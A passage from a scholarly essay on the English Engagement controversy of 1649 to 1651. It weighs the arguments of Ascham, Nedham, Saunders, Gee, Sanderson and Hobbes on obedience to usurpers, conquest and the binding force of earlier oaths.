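Ascham's later pamphlets put more weight on what the usurper commands. *The Bounds and Bonds of Publique Obedience* (1649), his answer to *The Grand Case of Conscience Stated* and other Presbyterian critics, defends submission to a government "supposed unlawfull, but commanding lawfull things", as its full title puts it. In 1650 he replied to Robert Sanderson, the royalist casuist who had compared submitting to a usurper with submitting to a highway robber. In an extract from the reply printed by Reformed Books Online, he asks whether the thing commanded matters more than the qualifications of the person commanding it. His example is a judge or justice of the peace who holds his commission "from any governor whatever".

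The example helps to explain why Ascham would let a man serve a usurper as a judge but not as a soldier. The soldier serves an end that his conscience condemns, while the judge who sentences a murderer does something that somebody ought to do whoever is in power. Edward Gee, the Presbyterian minister who thought that people could pay a usurper's taxes as a kind of ransom, would not let them hold public office under him. Soldiers can take a tax by force, but a man usually has to agree to become a judge, and by serving as one he helps the usurper to govern. Ascham has the stronger argument here, at least over ordinary criminal justice. If every honest man followed Gee's rule, the country would have either no courts or dishonest ones until the rightful ruler returned, and he might never return.

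However, the lawfulness of a command cannot give the usurper authority. If a robber orders me to feed my children, I ought to feed them, but I ought to have done so anyway. Similarly, the judge's duty to do justice comes from the good that justice does. To show that the usurper's word creates a duty, Ascham would have to point to commands that people ought to obey *because* the usurper gave them. Some commands do fit this description, such as those that settle which court hears a case or when a tax falls due, because people need a common rule and only the government in possession can set one. But obeying such commands falls well short of allegiance. Burgess finds Ascham's thought untidy and says he piles up arguments that sometimes contradict one another. Part of the trouble is that self-preservation, possession and the lawfulness of the command each justify something different, and none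 justifies everything Ascham wanted.

### Nedham's case for the sword

Marchamont Nedham was a journalist who had edited a newsbook for Parliament and then one for the king. The republic jailed him in 1649, and he supported it after his release. In May 1650, as Charles II was agreeing terms with the Scots in return for an army, Nedham published *The Case of the Common-wealth of England Stated*, and the Council of State soon gave him a pension of £100 a year. On the title page he promised to prove the "equity, utility, and necessity" of submission against four groups of opponents: royalists, Scots, Presbyterians and Levellers (radicals who wanted a government based on popular consent and a wide vote). He argued that each group was unlikely to win and that the nation would suffer if it did.

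Ascham had put titles aside because nobody could be sure of them, but Nedham argued in his second chapter that the power of the sword is and always has been "the Foundation of all Titles to Government". He supported this with a history of conquests, from the ancient empires to the peoples who had invaded England. Like Rous, he cited William I and Henry VII, from whom the royalists' own claim descended. If victory had given those kings a title to rule, Nedham saw no reason why it should not give the Rump one.

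He also concluded that a king who fights his people and loses forfeits his share of power to the victors, and that a government set up by the victorious part of the people is as valid as if the whole had agreed to it. He argued that people who refuse to submit lose any claim to the government's protection. The Engagement Act's bar on lawsuits rested on the same principle.

Pollex (2018), in *The Idea of Conquest in Early Modern British Political Discourse*, distinguishes three kinds of argument in the controversy. Some writers relied on possession alone, however a ruler had gained it. Others claimed a right of conquest as the outcome of a just war, and a third group tried to combine conquest with consent. Nedham uses the first two. The argument from a just war gives the republic a better title to rule, but only for readers who think Parliament's war was just. Many of those he had to persuade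 did not, or thought it had stopped being just at Pride's Purge.

His reliance on conquest also reversed his side's earlier position. Pollex shows that in 1642 and 1643 royalist pamphleteers argued that conquest could create absolute authority, and Parliament's writers denied it. The Levellers traced the oppression of the English people to the Norman Conquest. Now a defender of the republic was telling readers who had fought the king on those principles that the sword had always been the source of right.

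*The Grand Case of Conscience Stated* had objected to Rous's history that what people did does not show what was right, and the same objection applies to Nedham's. Most farms in England had probably changed hands by violence at some time, but a man who throws his neighbour out of a farmhouse today does not own it. Still, given Nedham's history, anyone who accepted the Tudors and Stuarts had to explain how a government that began badly could become legitimate. *The Grand Case* had done so by appealing to a later agreement between the conqueror and the nation.

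A second edition added a nine-page appendix of extracts from Salmasius and Hobbes, both of whom Nedham named on the title page. Salmasius was a French scholar who had written a defence of Charles I for the royalists, so they could not easily dismiss him as a friend of the republic. In *De Corpore Politico*, which had just come out, Hobbes argued that a man gives up the right to defend himself by his own power because he expects security from those to whom he gives it. Nedham argued that only the existing government could supply this security in England, so it was unreasonable to save one's obedience for Charles II.

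The appendix offers a reason why people should submit, which is that they receive security in exchange for obedience. The chapter on the sword had not given them such a reason, since conquest may explain why people obey but not why they should. The two arguments are hard to combine. If people owe obedience in return for security, then winning a war matters only because it enables the winner to protect them, and a conqueror who left them exposed to robbery and invasion would have no claim on them. A year later, in *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined conquest itself in terms of the subject's submission.

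### "Plenary possession makes a lawfull power"

Rous had told his readers that they could obey the Rump even if it was unlawful. Within two years, some of the Rump's defenders no longer conceded that it might be unlawful. According to Skinner, whose account Burgess summarises, later engagers began to doubt whether they needed to call a usurping power unjust at all, and then adopted the axiom that possession itself gives a title.

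Richard Saunders, a Devon minister, put that axiom on the title page of *Plenary possession makes a lawfull power* (1651), a sermon he preached to the judges at the Exeter assizes on 23 March 1650 (1651 by the modern calendar). These judges held their posts from the republic and were about to try people in its name, so it was useful for them to hear that it was a lawful government and not merely one they could tolerate.

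In his sermon on Romans 13, Saunders says that Paul wrote "as a Divine" and did not discuss whether the powers of his day were lawful or usurped, "though there was room enough for such a dispute". He takes "powers" to mean whoever rules, under any form of government. Some of the republic's critics held that the Greek word refers in scripture only to lawful authority. Saunders calls this a "new notion", invented to weaken the text. He says that scholars may narrow a word's sense to mark a distinction, but that this does not change what Paul meant by it.

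He also explains why Paul wrote of powers and not of kings or emperors. Following Pareus, the commentator whom Rous had used, he takes Paul to be speaking less of the individuals in office than of the civil order that God set up "for Common good and safety". People who look at their rulers as individuals will often find failings and reasons not to submit, but they will see better reason to submit if they consider what the order is for.

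This is a good argument for the claim in the sermon's second title, that *subjection* to the powers in being is lawful and necessary. The first title makes a different claim, that possession makes the *power* lawful. If Saunders is right about the Greek, and Paul tells Christians to obey whoever rules, Paul might do so because anyone who rules has a right to, or because disobedience does more harm than a bad ruler. The meaning of the word does not settle which. If Paul declined to discuss whether the emperors were usurpers, as Saunders says, his silence cannot show that they were not usurpers. The step from a duty to obey to a right to rule needs a further premise, which for many supporters of the republic was God's providence.

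### What God permits

The providential argument was hard for a seventeenth-century Protestant to ignore. It held that nothing happens unless God wills it, so God must have given Parliament's army its victories and let it overthrow the king. The new rulers therefore held their power from God, as Paul says all rulers do. Smart (1978), in *Liberty and Authority*, identifies this reliance on providence with the Independents around Cromwell and sees it as a departure from older Calvinist teaching. Earlier Calvinists believed just as firmly that God governs the world. But they thought that the age of miracles was over and that God now appointed rulers indirectly, through the consent of the people, so a military victory could not show whom God had appointed.

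The fullest reply to the engagers from this side was *An Exercitation concerning Usurped Powers*. It is dated 1650, but the bookseller George Thomason, who recorded when he acquired his pamphlets, marked his copy 18 December 1649, two weeks before Parliament passed the Engagement Act. Cataloguers disagree about whether Richard Hollingworth or Edward Gee wrote it, and Burgess treats it as Gee's. *An Exercitation* argues that people do not owe usurpers the obedience they owe lawful magistrates, and it tries to answer the engagers' recent pamphlets one argument at a time.

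Gee's main answer to the argument from providence is that God may permit something without authorising it. Burglaries happen under God's providence as much as coronations do, yet nobody thinks a successful burglar owns what he stole. People therefore need another test, such as scripture, the law or the consent of the nation, to tell which successes God approves. They can apply that test directly to the Rump, so its victories are irrelevant to whether it has authority.

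The language of providence settled little, since even ministers who would obey the republic but not sign its Engagement used it. The *Humble Proposals*, published by Edward Reynolds and others in 1650 and reprinted by Reformed Books Online, accepts that God's providence may "disable one government from affording protection" and let another provide it. From this it derives only a duty to live quietly under the new government.

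The engagers had a better reply, part of which is in Saunders's sermon. They could say that God commands civil order and that only one body of men can keep it at a given moment. People must therefore obey that body for the sake of order, however wickedly it came to power. This answers Gee's point about permission because it does not treat success as a mark of approval, but it gives up the argument from providence. The reply is close to Rous's claim that the alternative to obedience is confusion, and adds God's command to keep order. It supports obedience as far as order requires it, but gives the men in power no title to rule.

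*The Exercitation Answered* (1650), one of the direct replies to Gee, argued that the Rump's rule was not a usurpation, and also that people must obey powers in possession even if they "unlawfully enter'd". Only the second argument addresses Gee's case on his own terms. Burgess judges that later defenders of the providential view saw the weaknesses Gee had pointed out and tried, "rather unsuccessfully", to avoid them. He also quotes two historians who side with Gee. Perez Zagorin thought that nobody who supported the republic on principle could really answer him, and Smart thought that Gee had the best of his exchange with John Dury, a minister who wrote several pamphlets for the Engagement.

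### Obedience to every victor

The other main objection was that the theory would help the next usurper as much as this one. Sanderson raised it against Ascham in a 1649 letter, to which Ascham later replied. He reduced the book to two principles. The first was that self-preservation comes before every other obligation between human beings. The second was that an oath binds a man only as far as he meant it to, and that nobody means to bind himself to something that would endanger him. Sanderson thought these principles would encourage "daring and ambitious spirits to attempt continual innovations", since such men would know that everyone had to submit if they won. He added that the rightful ruler could then never recover his throne "without a miracle".

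The ministers' *Humble Proposals* turned the same point against the republic. If the ministers had to support this government because it held power, they would be bound by "parity of reason" to support any later one that overthrew it. Gee argued similarly that the theory legitimises tyranny. Writers of the time called a man a tyrant either because he had taken power without right or because he abused a lawful power. If possession is enough to make a ruler lawful, nobody can be a tyrant in the first sense once he has won. Burgess notes that Hobbes accepted this consequence. For Hobbes, "tyrant" was only what people called a king they disliked. The engagers who went on writing of usurpers and unjust powers could not avoid the objection in this way.

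Ascham's best answer is the distinction he began with. Whoever starts a war must justify it, and most usurpers cannot. Ascham excuses the people a usurper conquers, but not the usurper. In that sense his theory does not license rebellion, and it even forbids people to help start one without a very clear cause.

Sanderson, however, was worried about incentives. An ambitious man may not care whether a casuist condemns him if the casuist also tells everyone to pay the taxes he levies. Ransoms raise a similar difficulty. A family that pays a kidnapper acts reasonably, but every payment makes kidnapping more profitable. A rule against paying might protect people in the long run, but it would sacrifice the present victims. Ascham writes for those victims. A ploughman in an occupied village has almost no influence on whether some general will attempt a coup thirty years later, and it is a great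 deal to ask him to lose his farm to discourage one. This seems a sufficient answer for taxes and everyday obedience. People have mostly submitted to conquerors whatever the casuists told them, so a book that excuses them probably adds little to a usurper's confidence.

Ascham's appeal to the ploughman's safety is not enough to justify final allegiance. A man can keep his farm by paying and staying quiet. If he also gives the new ruler his full loyalty, he promises not to help the old one return, and that promise makes the usurpation permanent. Under Sanderson's rule, a subject who complies must stay free to help the rightful ruler later. This gives the usurper much less than Ascham does, but it gives the ploughman nearly as much safety, unless the usurper will not leave people alone until they swear.

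Nedham and Saunders are more exposed to the objection than Ascham is. If the sword founds every title, a successful rebel acquires the right to rule as well as a position in which he is to be obeyed. Burgess remarks that the later move to possession as a title only made Gee's criticisms more effective. An engager could reply that the theory protects whoever is in power now, since every rebel is in the wrong until he wins. That gave the republic some help against plots, but it also meant that its supporters' duty to it would end when it lost power.

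In April 1653, Cromwell used soldiers to turn the Rump out of its chamber. Burgess lists a pamphlet from that year that argued on de facto grounds that supreme authority now belonged to the new council of state and not to the Parliament. In 1654 Nedham published another *Case of the Commonwealth*, this time for Cromwell's Protectorate. The members of the Rump could still say that Cromwell had wronged them, but they had relied on writers who taught the English to obey whoever had won. In 1689 a London publisher reprinted Ascham, without his name, for subjects of another new government.

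## Whether earlier oaths forbade the new promise

A man could accept everything the engagers wrote about power and still refuse to sign, because he had already promised his loyalty to somebody else. Many men had taken the older oaths of allegiance, the Solemn League and Covenant (Parliament's alliance with the Scots), or both. Vallance (2001), in *Oaths, Casuistry, and Equivocation*, argues that the controversy was mainly about how an oath binds and whether a man may lawfully swear two oaths that seem to contradict each other. Skinner and other historians had concentrated on the duty to obey whoever holds power.

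These writers understood an oath as a promise that calls on God to witness it and to punish the swearer if he breaks it. In the *Humble Proposals*, which Reformed Books Online reprints, ministers recalled that they had taken the Covenant with hands raised to God and for "all the days of our lives". They feared that if they signed the Engagement, people would think that ministers "esteem oaths as changeable as opinions".

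### Impossible promises and unstated conditions

Rous agreed that oaths are sacred but argued that "to impossible things there is no obligation". Men who had sworn to preserve the king's person could not do so once he was dead. *The Grand Case of Conscience Stated* accepted this for people who had tried to save him, but not for those who had killed him. A wife who promises to be faithful as long as her husband lives does not keep her word by murdering him to marry someone else. A tenant who owes rent as long as he lives in a house cannot end the bargain by pulling the house down.

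Ascham replied in the second half of *The Bounds and Bonds of Publique Obedience*, which has a modern edition titled *Anthony Ascham on the Expiring of the Solemn League & Covenant*. He granted that people who break lawful contracts by violence sin grievously, but asked what this had to do with those who had used no violence and could not prevent it. This was a fair answer for most readers, who had neither tried the king nor guarded the scaffold. But it released them only from protecting the dead king. His son was alive, and helping him was dangerous but not impossible. Sanderson, in *Nine Cases of Conscience*, held that force can suspend the exercise of allegiance but cannot remove the duty, which a subject must act on again once the force is gone. In the same way, a bankrupt who cannot pay this year still owes the money, and must pay it if he inherits a fortune next year.

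Ascham also returned to his idea that promises carry unspoken conditions. He argued that swearing to a promise adds God's penalty for breaking it but does not enlarge what the person promised, so an oath carries the same conditions as a plain promise.

*The Grand Case* had argued that if inconvenience can cancel an oath, then David was much mistaken in Psalm 15, which praises the man who swears to his own hurt and does not change. It noted that Parliament had explained away its earlier declarations in favour of monarchy by saying that it had meant them when it made them. It warned that people who lent Parliament money, or soldiers who served it on a promise of pay, might expect the same treatment.

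Ascham answered that the psalm is about a man who merely changes his mind, and that a change of mind does not release him from his oath. Ascham was concerned with changes in other people and in circumstances. For example, if I promise Titius a sword and he then goes mad, I do not have to give it to him.

The example is convincing because Titius would be dangerous with the sword, and neither of us wanted that when I made the promise. A king's defeat is different because kings wanted oaths of allegiance largely for the day when somebody tried to overthrow them. An oath that bound subjects only while the king was winning would have been nearly useless to him. Ascham concedes that convenience cannot release anyone from an oath, but he does not show that the king's defeat can.

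Samuel Eaton, an Independent minister, proposed a better-justified condition. His paper survives in the reply to it, Gee's *A Vindication of the Oath of Allegiance* (1650). Eaton argued that government exists for the good of the governed, so an oath of allegiance is lawful only if it is mutual and conditional. On this view, Charles released his subjects from their oath when he made war on them. Eaton added that nobody should swear loyalty to an heir, who might turn out to be "a wise man or a fool".

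Gee answered that a man who swears without enough thought does wrong but must still keep the oath if what he swore to do is lawful, just as the leaders of Israel had to keep the oath they rashly swore to the Gibeonites. This answers the point about heirs but not the claim that the king had broken his side of the bargain. Sanderson supplies a possible answer to that claim in another of his cases, about a father who had vowed never to give his daughter any money. He says that a parent and child must each do their duty even if the other fails, unlike princes bound by a treaty, where one side's breach frees the other. A royalist who thought of the king as the father of his people could say the same of allegiance. Eaton thought that the people had set up kings for their own benefit, so he had no reason to accept the comparison.

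Eaton's condition also gives a de facto theory less support than it seems to. It releases subjects from a king who wrongs them, whether he wins or loses, but not from a blameless king whom someone else has driven out.

### Who could release the subject

Eaton also argued that Parliament had imposed the Oath of Allegiance by statute and could take it away, just as Abraham could have excused his servant from the oath he made him swear. Gee replied that a court clerk reads the jurors their oath, but the jurors make it binding by swearing, and the court cannot release them from it. A person can waive only what others owe him. Subjects had promised their allegiance to the king, so Parliament had no right to give it up on his behalf. Biblical law did allow a superior to cancel a dependant's vow, but only on the day he heard of it, whereas Parliament had composed this oath and its members had sworn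 it. Gee also quoted the oath itself, in which the swearer declares that neither the pope "nor any person whatsoever" can absolve him.

This seems to answer Eaton's second argument completely. It also implies that the king could release his subjects, and by the end of 1650 royalists were repeating a rumour that Charles II had allowed his supporters to sign.

### Heirs and successors

The oath promised allegiance to the king and his "heirs and successors". Rous argued that "successors" would be superfluous if it meant only "heirs". He suggested asking ordinary people, rather than lawyers, who succeeded William the Conqueror and Richard III. They would say William Rufus and Henry VII, although neither was the heir. He concluded that a successor is whoever actually follows in the government, so men who had sworn to the king's successors now owed allegiance to the Rump.

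The critic replied that oaths often use two words for one thing, and that the phrase means heirs who succeed, or the next lawful claimant if the family dies out. He also used Rous's own test of ordinary speech. If agitators deposed their general and ran the army as they pleased, nobody would call them his successors, because his post would no longer exist. Similarly, an ordinary man asked in 1649 who had succeeded Charles I might well have said that nobody had. Rous's reading also fails for the Oath of Supremacy, because its wording was "heirs and lawful successors".

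### Whether the Covenant had expired

Presbyterians usually cared more about the Covenant than about the older oaths. Ascham argued that the Covenant had lapsed through no fault of the English people. He described it as a league between two nations, in which private men had promised to act only under their own country's supreme authority. The Scots broke the league when they invaded England in 1648, and the English government meant to direct their efforts had since changed. He said that if one part of a league fails, the whole fails. The words "all the days of our lives" did not alter this, since some couples lawfully divorce even though they married for life.

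Rous had already disagreed with part of this. He asked whether people had promised God to fight heresy and reform their lives "only till our Enemies were overcome". He thought the clauses on religion still held and only the one about the king's person had ended. But that clause also promised to preserve the king's authority. Rous's critic argued that a man's rights include his heir's right to inherit, so the promise still held after the king's death. The critic added that every part of the Covenant bound its takers for life.

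Ascham's argument from the Scottish invasion justifies less than he claims. If two neighbours agree to look after a third man's house and one robs the other, the victim owes the robber nothing more under the agreement, but he may still owe something to the owner. Ascham could reply that Charles had always rejected the Covenant and so had never accepted its promises. That is a good point about what the swearers owed the king, but it does not cover the promises they had made to God.

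Ascham argued more convincingly that the Covenant did not authorise private men to start a war against the new government. But this did not answer the ministers, who were asking only to be allowed not to sign the Engagement.

### A royalist asks whether he may sign

In December 1650 a man Sanderson did not know sent a servant several days' journey to ask whether he might take the Engagement. He enclosed eight arguments and asked in a postscript whether a man may sign in his own sense if the words have more than one meaning. Sanderson replied on 20 December.

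Sanderson begins with the duty of allegiance, which he says every subject owes to his country's sovereign by the law of nature, whether or not he has sworn it. A man who believes that the king is sovereign therefore sins if he transfers his allegiance to anyone else or promises something that would prevent him from helping the king later. So although Sanderson and the Presbyterians might both hesitate over the Engagement, he thinks that the Covenant, one of the oaths they appealed to, was itself a breach of allegiance and had been unlawful from the start.

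He then asks what the words of the Engagement could mean, and finds three phrases that a reasonable man could take in two ways.

| Words of the Engagement | Sense that binds to more | Sense that binds to less |
|---|---|---|
| "true and faithful" | The allegiance once due to the king, now due to the new rulers by right | The good faith of a prisoner of war, who promises not to attack his captors while he is in their power |
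| "the Commonwealth of England" | The party in power, as the rightful sovereign | The English nation, whoever governs it |
| "as it is now established, without a King or House of Lords" | Approval of the change of government | A description of the government that England happens to have |

A royalist could not sign the Engagement in its higher sense. In the lower sense, he promised only that, while he lived under the new rulers' "power and protection", he would attempt nothing hostile against them and do his part for the country's safety. Sanderson has in mind things like the courts, trade and defence against foreigners.

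Sanderson says that a promise must follow the meaning of the person who requires it, as far as the words and the nature of the business make that meaning clear, because the promise is for that person's benefit. But if the words fairly allow two meanings, the promiser may take the one that binds him to less without asking which one the other party intends, because the other party chose the words and could have made them stricter. This holds even if the other party left the words vague on purpose and secretly hopes for more.

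Sanderson found evidence on both sides about which meaning Parliament had declared. He admitted that its members wanted to keep their power and would have liked everyone to acknowledge their title. But he had heard that they had voted down a stronger wording, and that people who pressed others to sign had often assured them that the promise meant no more than living quietly. He also reasoned that the new rulers knew the royalists thought them usurpers, and so could hardly expect more from them than the promise to keep the peace that people usually give a usurper.

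For Sanderson, whether it is lawful to take the Engagement depends on the person taking it. A man must not sign if he intends to break the promise, thinks it conflicts with his allegiance, or is still in doubt. But he may have honestly examined the question and believe that the lower sense is the intended one, and that the promise will end when he is free to act for the king again. If he then signs to avoid extreme loss, Sanderson writes, "since his own heart condemneth him not, neither will I".

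A royalist landlord who accepted this advice could sign, regain his right to sue for rent and live peaceably, but he could not join a plot while he was in the republic's power. If the king's army freed his county, he could join it the next day. The promise therefore protected the republic against peacetime conspiracies, but much less against an invasion that had begun to succeed.

### The limit of a loose reading

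Under Sanderson's rule, a man equivocates when he gives his words a meaning he can see is plainly different from the one they express. A borrower in London who promises to repay ten pounds but privately means Scots pounds, which were worth a twelfth as much, is cheating, because he knows what "ten pounds" means in London. But if the lender asked only for repayment "in the spring", the borrower may wait until May, even if he suspects the lender was hoping for March.

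Sanderson's advice is consistent with his earlier attack on Ascham, because he sets the limit by what the other side's words mean, not by what the swearer privately meant.

It is less clear whether Sanderson's reading of the Engagement passes his own test. "True and faithful" came from the old oath to the king, so by common usage it pointed to the higher sense, and Sanderson does not discuss this. He could have supported his reading with the Engagement Act's preamble about living quietly, and with the councillors' stricter promise, which shows that Parliament knew how to ask for more. On balance, the lower sense seems defensible, though less clearly than his letter suggests.

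At the end of the letter, Sanderson asks his correspondent not to circulate copies, partly because the men in power might punish him, and partly because they might find the words "too light" and impose a heavier promise. He evidently suspected that they would not accept the lower sense if they knew how many people relied on it. His rule allows a man to ignore their secret hope for a stronger promise. But the ministers had already warned Parliament that many subscribers were using the Engagement as a cover for their old loyalties, which suggests that the republic could learn little from signatures given in this sense.

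Vallance finds that Anglican writers advised in print against subscribing to the Engagement but, in two manuscript cases, allowed correspondents to take it. Sanderson's letter, published in a collection after his death, is private advice of this kind. The difference between the printed and private advice need not be hypocrisy, because Sanderson thought that if he published a general permission, many people would "swallow it whole without chewing", or conclude that they no longer owed the king anything. It is also easier to give permission in a letter than in a pamphlet when it depends on what a particular man believes and how much he stands to lose.

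### Oaths and protection

Vallance's thesis fits much of this material. Ascham devoted nearly half of *Bounds and Bonds* to the Covenant, and Burgess's view of the controversy also supports the thesis. Vallance adds that the republic's supporters treated oaths as conditional, while its opponents thought them indissoluble, whatever the other party did. His description of the opponents fits Sanderson well but the Presbyterians less well. The Presbyterian who wrote *The Grand Case* had supported a war against a king to whom he had sworn allegiance, and said that he would oppose the son in the same way if the son broke the law.

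The debates about oaths and about power are also hard to separate. Rous's argument about successors works only if actual possession makes someone a successor, and Ascham's argument about the Covenant relies on the old government having gone. On the other side, Sanderson thought that even a man who had never sworn anything owed the king allegiance. Vallance seems right about what troubled people who had to sign. But the question underlying the dispute over oaths was whether a duty to a ruler survives his loss of power, and that question would have arisen without any oaths.

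Anyone who bases the duty to obey on protection alone has to explain what happens to a person who already owes loyalty to someone else. One answer is that all allegiance depends on protection, so the old duty ended when the king could no longer protect his subjects. This would free everyone to sign the Engagement, but it needs a better argument than Ascham's comparison with treaties, since it contradicts what most people thought they had sworn. It also implies that the Engagement added nothing to a duty that protection had already created, and anyone who replies that a promise does add something has to say the same of the earlier oaths.

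The other answer is that protection creates a new, limited duty beside the old one. Coke's Frenchman obeys the king of England while he is in England and remains a subject of the king of France. Sanderson in effect lets the royalist live as such a foreigner in his own country. Nobody then has to show that the old oaths were void, but the protector can claim only peaceable conduct, and only while his protection lasts. This answer gives little guidance when both claimants have armies in the field. When Charles II marched south to Worcester in 1651, a royalist on his route who had signed in the lower sense would have had to judge for himself whether he was still in the republic's power.

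## Hobbes's argument in Leviathan, 1651

Ascham had claimed that a king who loses possession of the country also loses his subjects' allegiance, but his comparison with treaties did not show why. Thomas Hobbes, an English philosopher who had lived in Paris since 1640 and had taught mathematics there to the future Charles II, gave a better argument in *Leviathan*. He bases allegiance on a promise that people make to be safe, and concludes that their allegiance lapses when the ruler can no longer protect them.

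*Leviathan* came out in London in 1651, a few months before Charles II lost the Battle of Worcester. In its last chapter, *A Review, and Conclusion*, Hobbes says that several recent English books had convinced him that people still did not know when a subject comes to owe obedience to a conqueror, or even what conquest is. He had linked obedience to protection in earlier works, as Brito Vieira (2015) points out in *Leviathan Contra Leviathan*, and Nedham had quoted one of those works.

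Hobbes begins with people who have no government. They each have what he calls the right of nature, the liberty to do whatever they think will keep them alive. Almost anything might be necessary for that, so everyone has a right to everything. This leads to a state of war in which people have little reason even to plant a field. They can work out by reasoning that they should seek peace if they can get it, give up their right to everything if others will do the same, and keep their covenants. A covenant is an agreement in which at least one side promises to do its part later.

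In chapter 21 Hobbes adds that there is "no obligation on any man" that does not arise from some act of his own. Coke had taught that subjects owe allegiance from birth by the law of nature, and Sanderson also based allegiance on that law. Hobbes denies that birth obliges even children. He says they owe obedience to whoever feeds them because "every man is supposed to promise" it to the person who can save or destroy him. His principle helps a man who was born a subject of Charles I and wants to be free of allegiance to Charles II. But it also means that nobody owes the Rump allegiance until he has submitted to it by some act of his own.

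### Promises made from fear

Hobbes describes two ways a ruler can gain supreme power, or sovereignty. In "institution", people agree with one another to obey a man or assembly. In "acquisition", a conqueror spares his enemies on condition that they obey him. An obvious objection is that a promise to a conqueror is not binding, because people make it only to avoid being killed.

Hobbes argued in chapter 14 that a promise made from fear can be binding. If an enemy spares a man's life in return for a promise of ransom, with no government over either of them, the man must pay because the enemy has done his part. In the same way, a weak prince who makes a bad peace out of fear must keep it. Even a man who promises money to a thief must pay until the civil law excuses him. Hobbes's general rule was that a man may promise from fear anything that he may lawfully do, and "what I lawfully covenant,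 I cannot lawfully break".

Hobbes also denies that fear makes an act involuntary. A man who throws his goods overboard in a storm does it willingly, since he could keep them and risk sinking. In chapter 20 Hobbes answers those who say that promises made out of fear are void. People who choose a ruler do so because they fear one another, and people who submit to a conqueror do so because they fear him. If fear made promises void, nobody in any country would have a duty to obey.

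Hobbes overlooks who causes the fear when he compares submitting to a conqueror with throwing cargo overboard in a storm or choosing a ruler out of fear. No person causes the storm, and a ruler whom frightened people choose has not usually threatened them, but a conqueror creates the danger from which he offers an escape. Hobbes can answer that where there is no common power, no threat is unjust, so the conqueror wrongs nobody by making one. This answer works for a foreign invader, but less well for the Rump, whose members had been the king's subjects when they went to war with him. By Hobbes's account, subjects who depose their sovereign break a covenant they made with every other subject, so the Rump's members would have wronged the people from whom they were demanding a promise.

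A practical defence of the rule is more convincing. If defeated people could not make binding promises, a victor would have little reason to trust them and might keep them in prison or kill them. Prisoners are therefore better off if their promises bind, which is a good reason to keep a promise that saved one's life. But this argument supports paying a ransom of £50 more clearly than it supports lifelong obedience.

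The rule about fear does not yet release anyone from Charles II, because Hobbes also holds that "a former covenant makes void a later". A man who has promised his obedience to one ruler cannot then promise it to another. Hobbes therefore faces the same difficulty as the men who had sworn allegiance to the king. He reduces it by denying that an oath adds anything to a promise, since a lawful promise already binds and an oath cannot make an unlawful one binding. He also says that nobody can covenant with God except through God's representative, who in a commonwealth is the sovereign alone, and he calls the claim to have made such a covenant against the sovereign an evident lie. The ministers who had sworn the Solemn League and Covenant would not have accepted that. Even if they had, their plain promise of allegiance to the king would still void a new one, unless it had ended.

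### Why the old duty ends

Hobbes writes that "the end [purpose] of obedience is protection", and that the duty of subjects to their sovereign lasts "as long, and no longer, than the power lasteth" by which he can protect them. His argument begins in chapter 14 with the claim that everyone who acts voluntarily aims at some good for himself. When a man gives up a right, we should therefore interpret his words by the good he expected in return, which is security. So he cannot have meant to give up the right to defend himself when nobody else will. If his words seem to say so, he did not understand how others would take them. A subject whose king can no longer protect him may therefore look after himself, including by finding another protector.

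Hobbes's argument improves on Ascham's because it bases the limit of obedience on the subject's reason for promising it, not on the habits of princes. It also explains why a king's defeat should release people from their promise when inconvenience does not, since a man who finds his taxes annoying is still getting the protection he promised obedience for.

The right to defend oneself does not obviously include the right to change sovereigns. Sanderson thought that a royalist in the republic's power could pay his taxes, keep the peace and remain the king's subject. If that is enough to keep him safe, he does not need to transfer his allegiance. Hobbes's argument is strongest when the conqueror will accept nothing less than full submission, because a man who has the right to save his life may then submit to save it. Sanderson's correspondent wanted to know whether the Engagement demanded that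 much.

At the end of chapter 29, Hobbes writes that nobody else's act can extinguish a monarch's right, although it can extinguish the subjects' duty. Charles II could therefore have a right to rule England while nobody in England had a duty to obey him. An assembly's right, however, "perisheth utterly" once someone suppresses its power, because the assembly no longer exists. By this rule the Rump lost its right to govern when Cromwell's soldiers cleared the chamber in April 1653, however badly he had treated its members.

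Hobbes argues that a captured king's subjects must go on obeying the magistrates he appointed unless he submits to the victor. If he submits, their duty to him ends and they too become the victor's subjects.

### Who may submit, and when

Hobbes disagrees with Nedham's claim that the power of the sword is the foundation of all titles to government. He writes, "It is not therefore the victory that giveth the right of dominion"; the right comes from the covenant of the defeated. *A Review, and Conclusion* defines conquest as "the Acquiring of the Right of Soveraignty by Victory", and the victor acquires this right when people promise him obedience in return for life and liberty. Hobbes says that a man who dies fighting is overcome but not conquered. As a comparison, he cites the Roman habit of calling a province "pacified" once its people had promised to do what Rome commanded.

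Hobbes argues that a subject may submit "if hee will" once his old protection has gone and the enemy's "Guards and Garrisons" control what he needs to live. Once he has submitted, by words or by some other clear sign, he must be a true subject and obey. Hobbes thus gives definite answers to when a subject may submit and when he must obey, two questions that Rous had treated as one.

If the king's troops leave a town and the republic's troops take it, a clothier there may submit to the republic even if the king still has an army forty miles away, because the republic's troops now control his workshop, the road to market and the farms that supply his food. If the king's troops retake the town and the republic can no longer protect him there, he may submit to the king. The same reasoning applies each time the town changes hands.

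Hobbes supports this verdict by pointing out that people everywhere think it lawful to pay contributions to an occupying army, although the money helps the enemy. He says that submission is also only a form of help, so it must be lawful too. Gee and Sanderson would have rejected this inference, since they thought that a payment does not change the payer's allegiance. Submission does change it, and the custom of paying contributions does not justify that change, so Hobbes needs his argument about the purpose of obedience.

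For Hobbes, a soldier has a second obligation besides the ordinary subject's. He may not submit while his side "keeps the field" and supplies him with a living in its armies or garrisons. A pikeman whose regiment is still fighting and feeding him cannot desert to the enemy on the ground that they hold his home village, although his brother the ploughman may submit there. Once the army breaks up, the pikeman is as free to submit as anyone else. He seems to be free as well if the army stays in the field but stops maintaining him, since Hobbes mentions both conditions. In chapter 21, Hobbes excuses some timid men from fighting, but not a man who enlists or takes the army's money.

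Hobbes argues that a prisoner in chains owes the victor nothing because he has made no covenant. The prisoner remains an enemy who may escape in any way he can, and he may even justly kill his captor. If the captor lets him walk about on his promise not to run away, he owes obedience, because he has given his word and the captor has trusted it. Hobbes calls the chained prisoner a slave and the one who has promised a servant. Slaves, he says, work to avoid cruel treatment and have no duty to work.

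The last case is a widow who runs a small inn under the new government. Nobody has asked her to promise obedience because nobody thinks she has enough power to matter. According to *A Review, and Conclusion*, she has promised it tacitly by living openly under the new rulers' protection. If she hid from them instead, they could treat her as a spy and put her to death, though Hobbes would not call her unjust. A person who was abroad when the country fell is not conquered, but takes on the same duty by returning and submitting.

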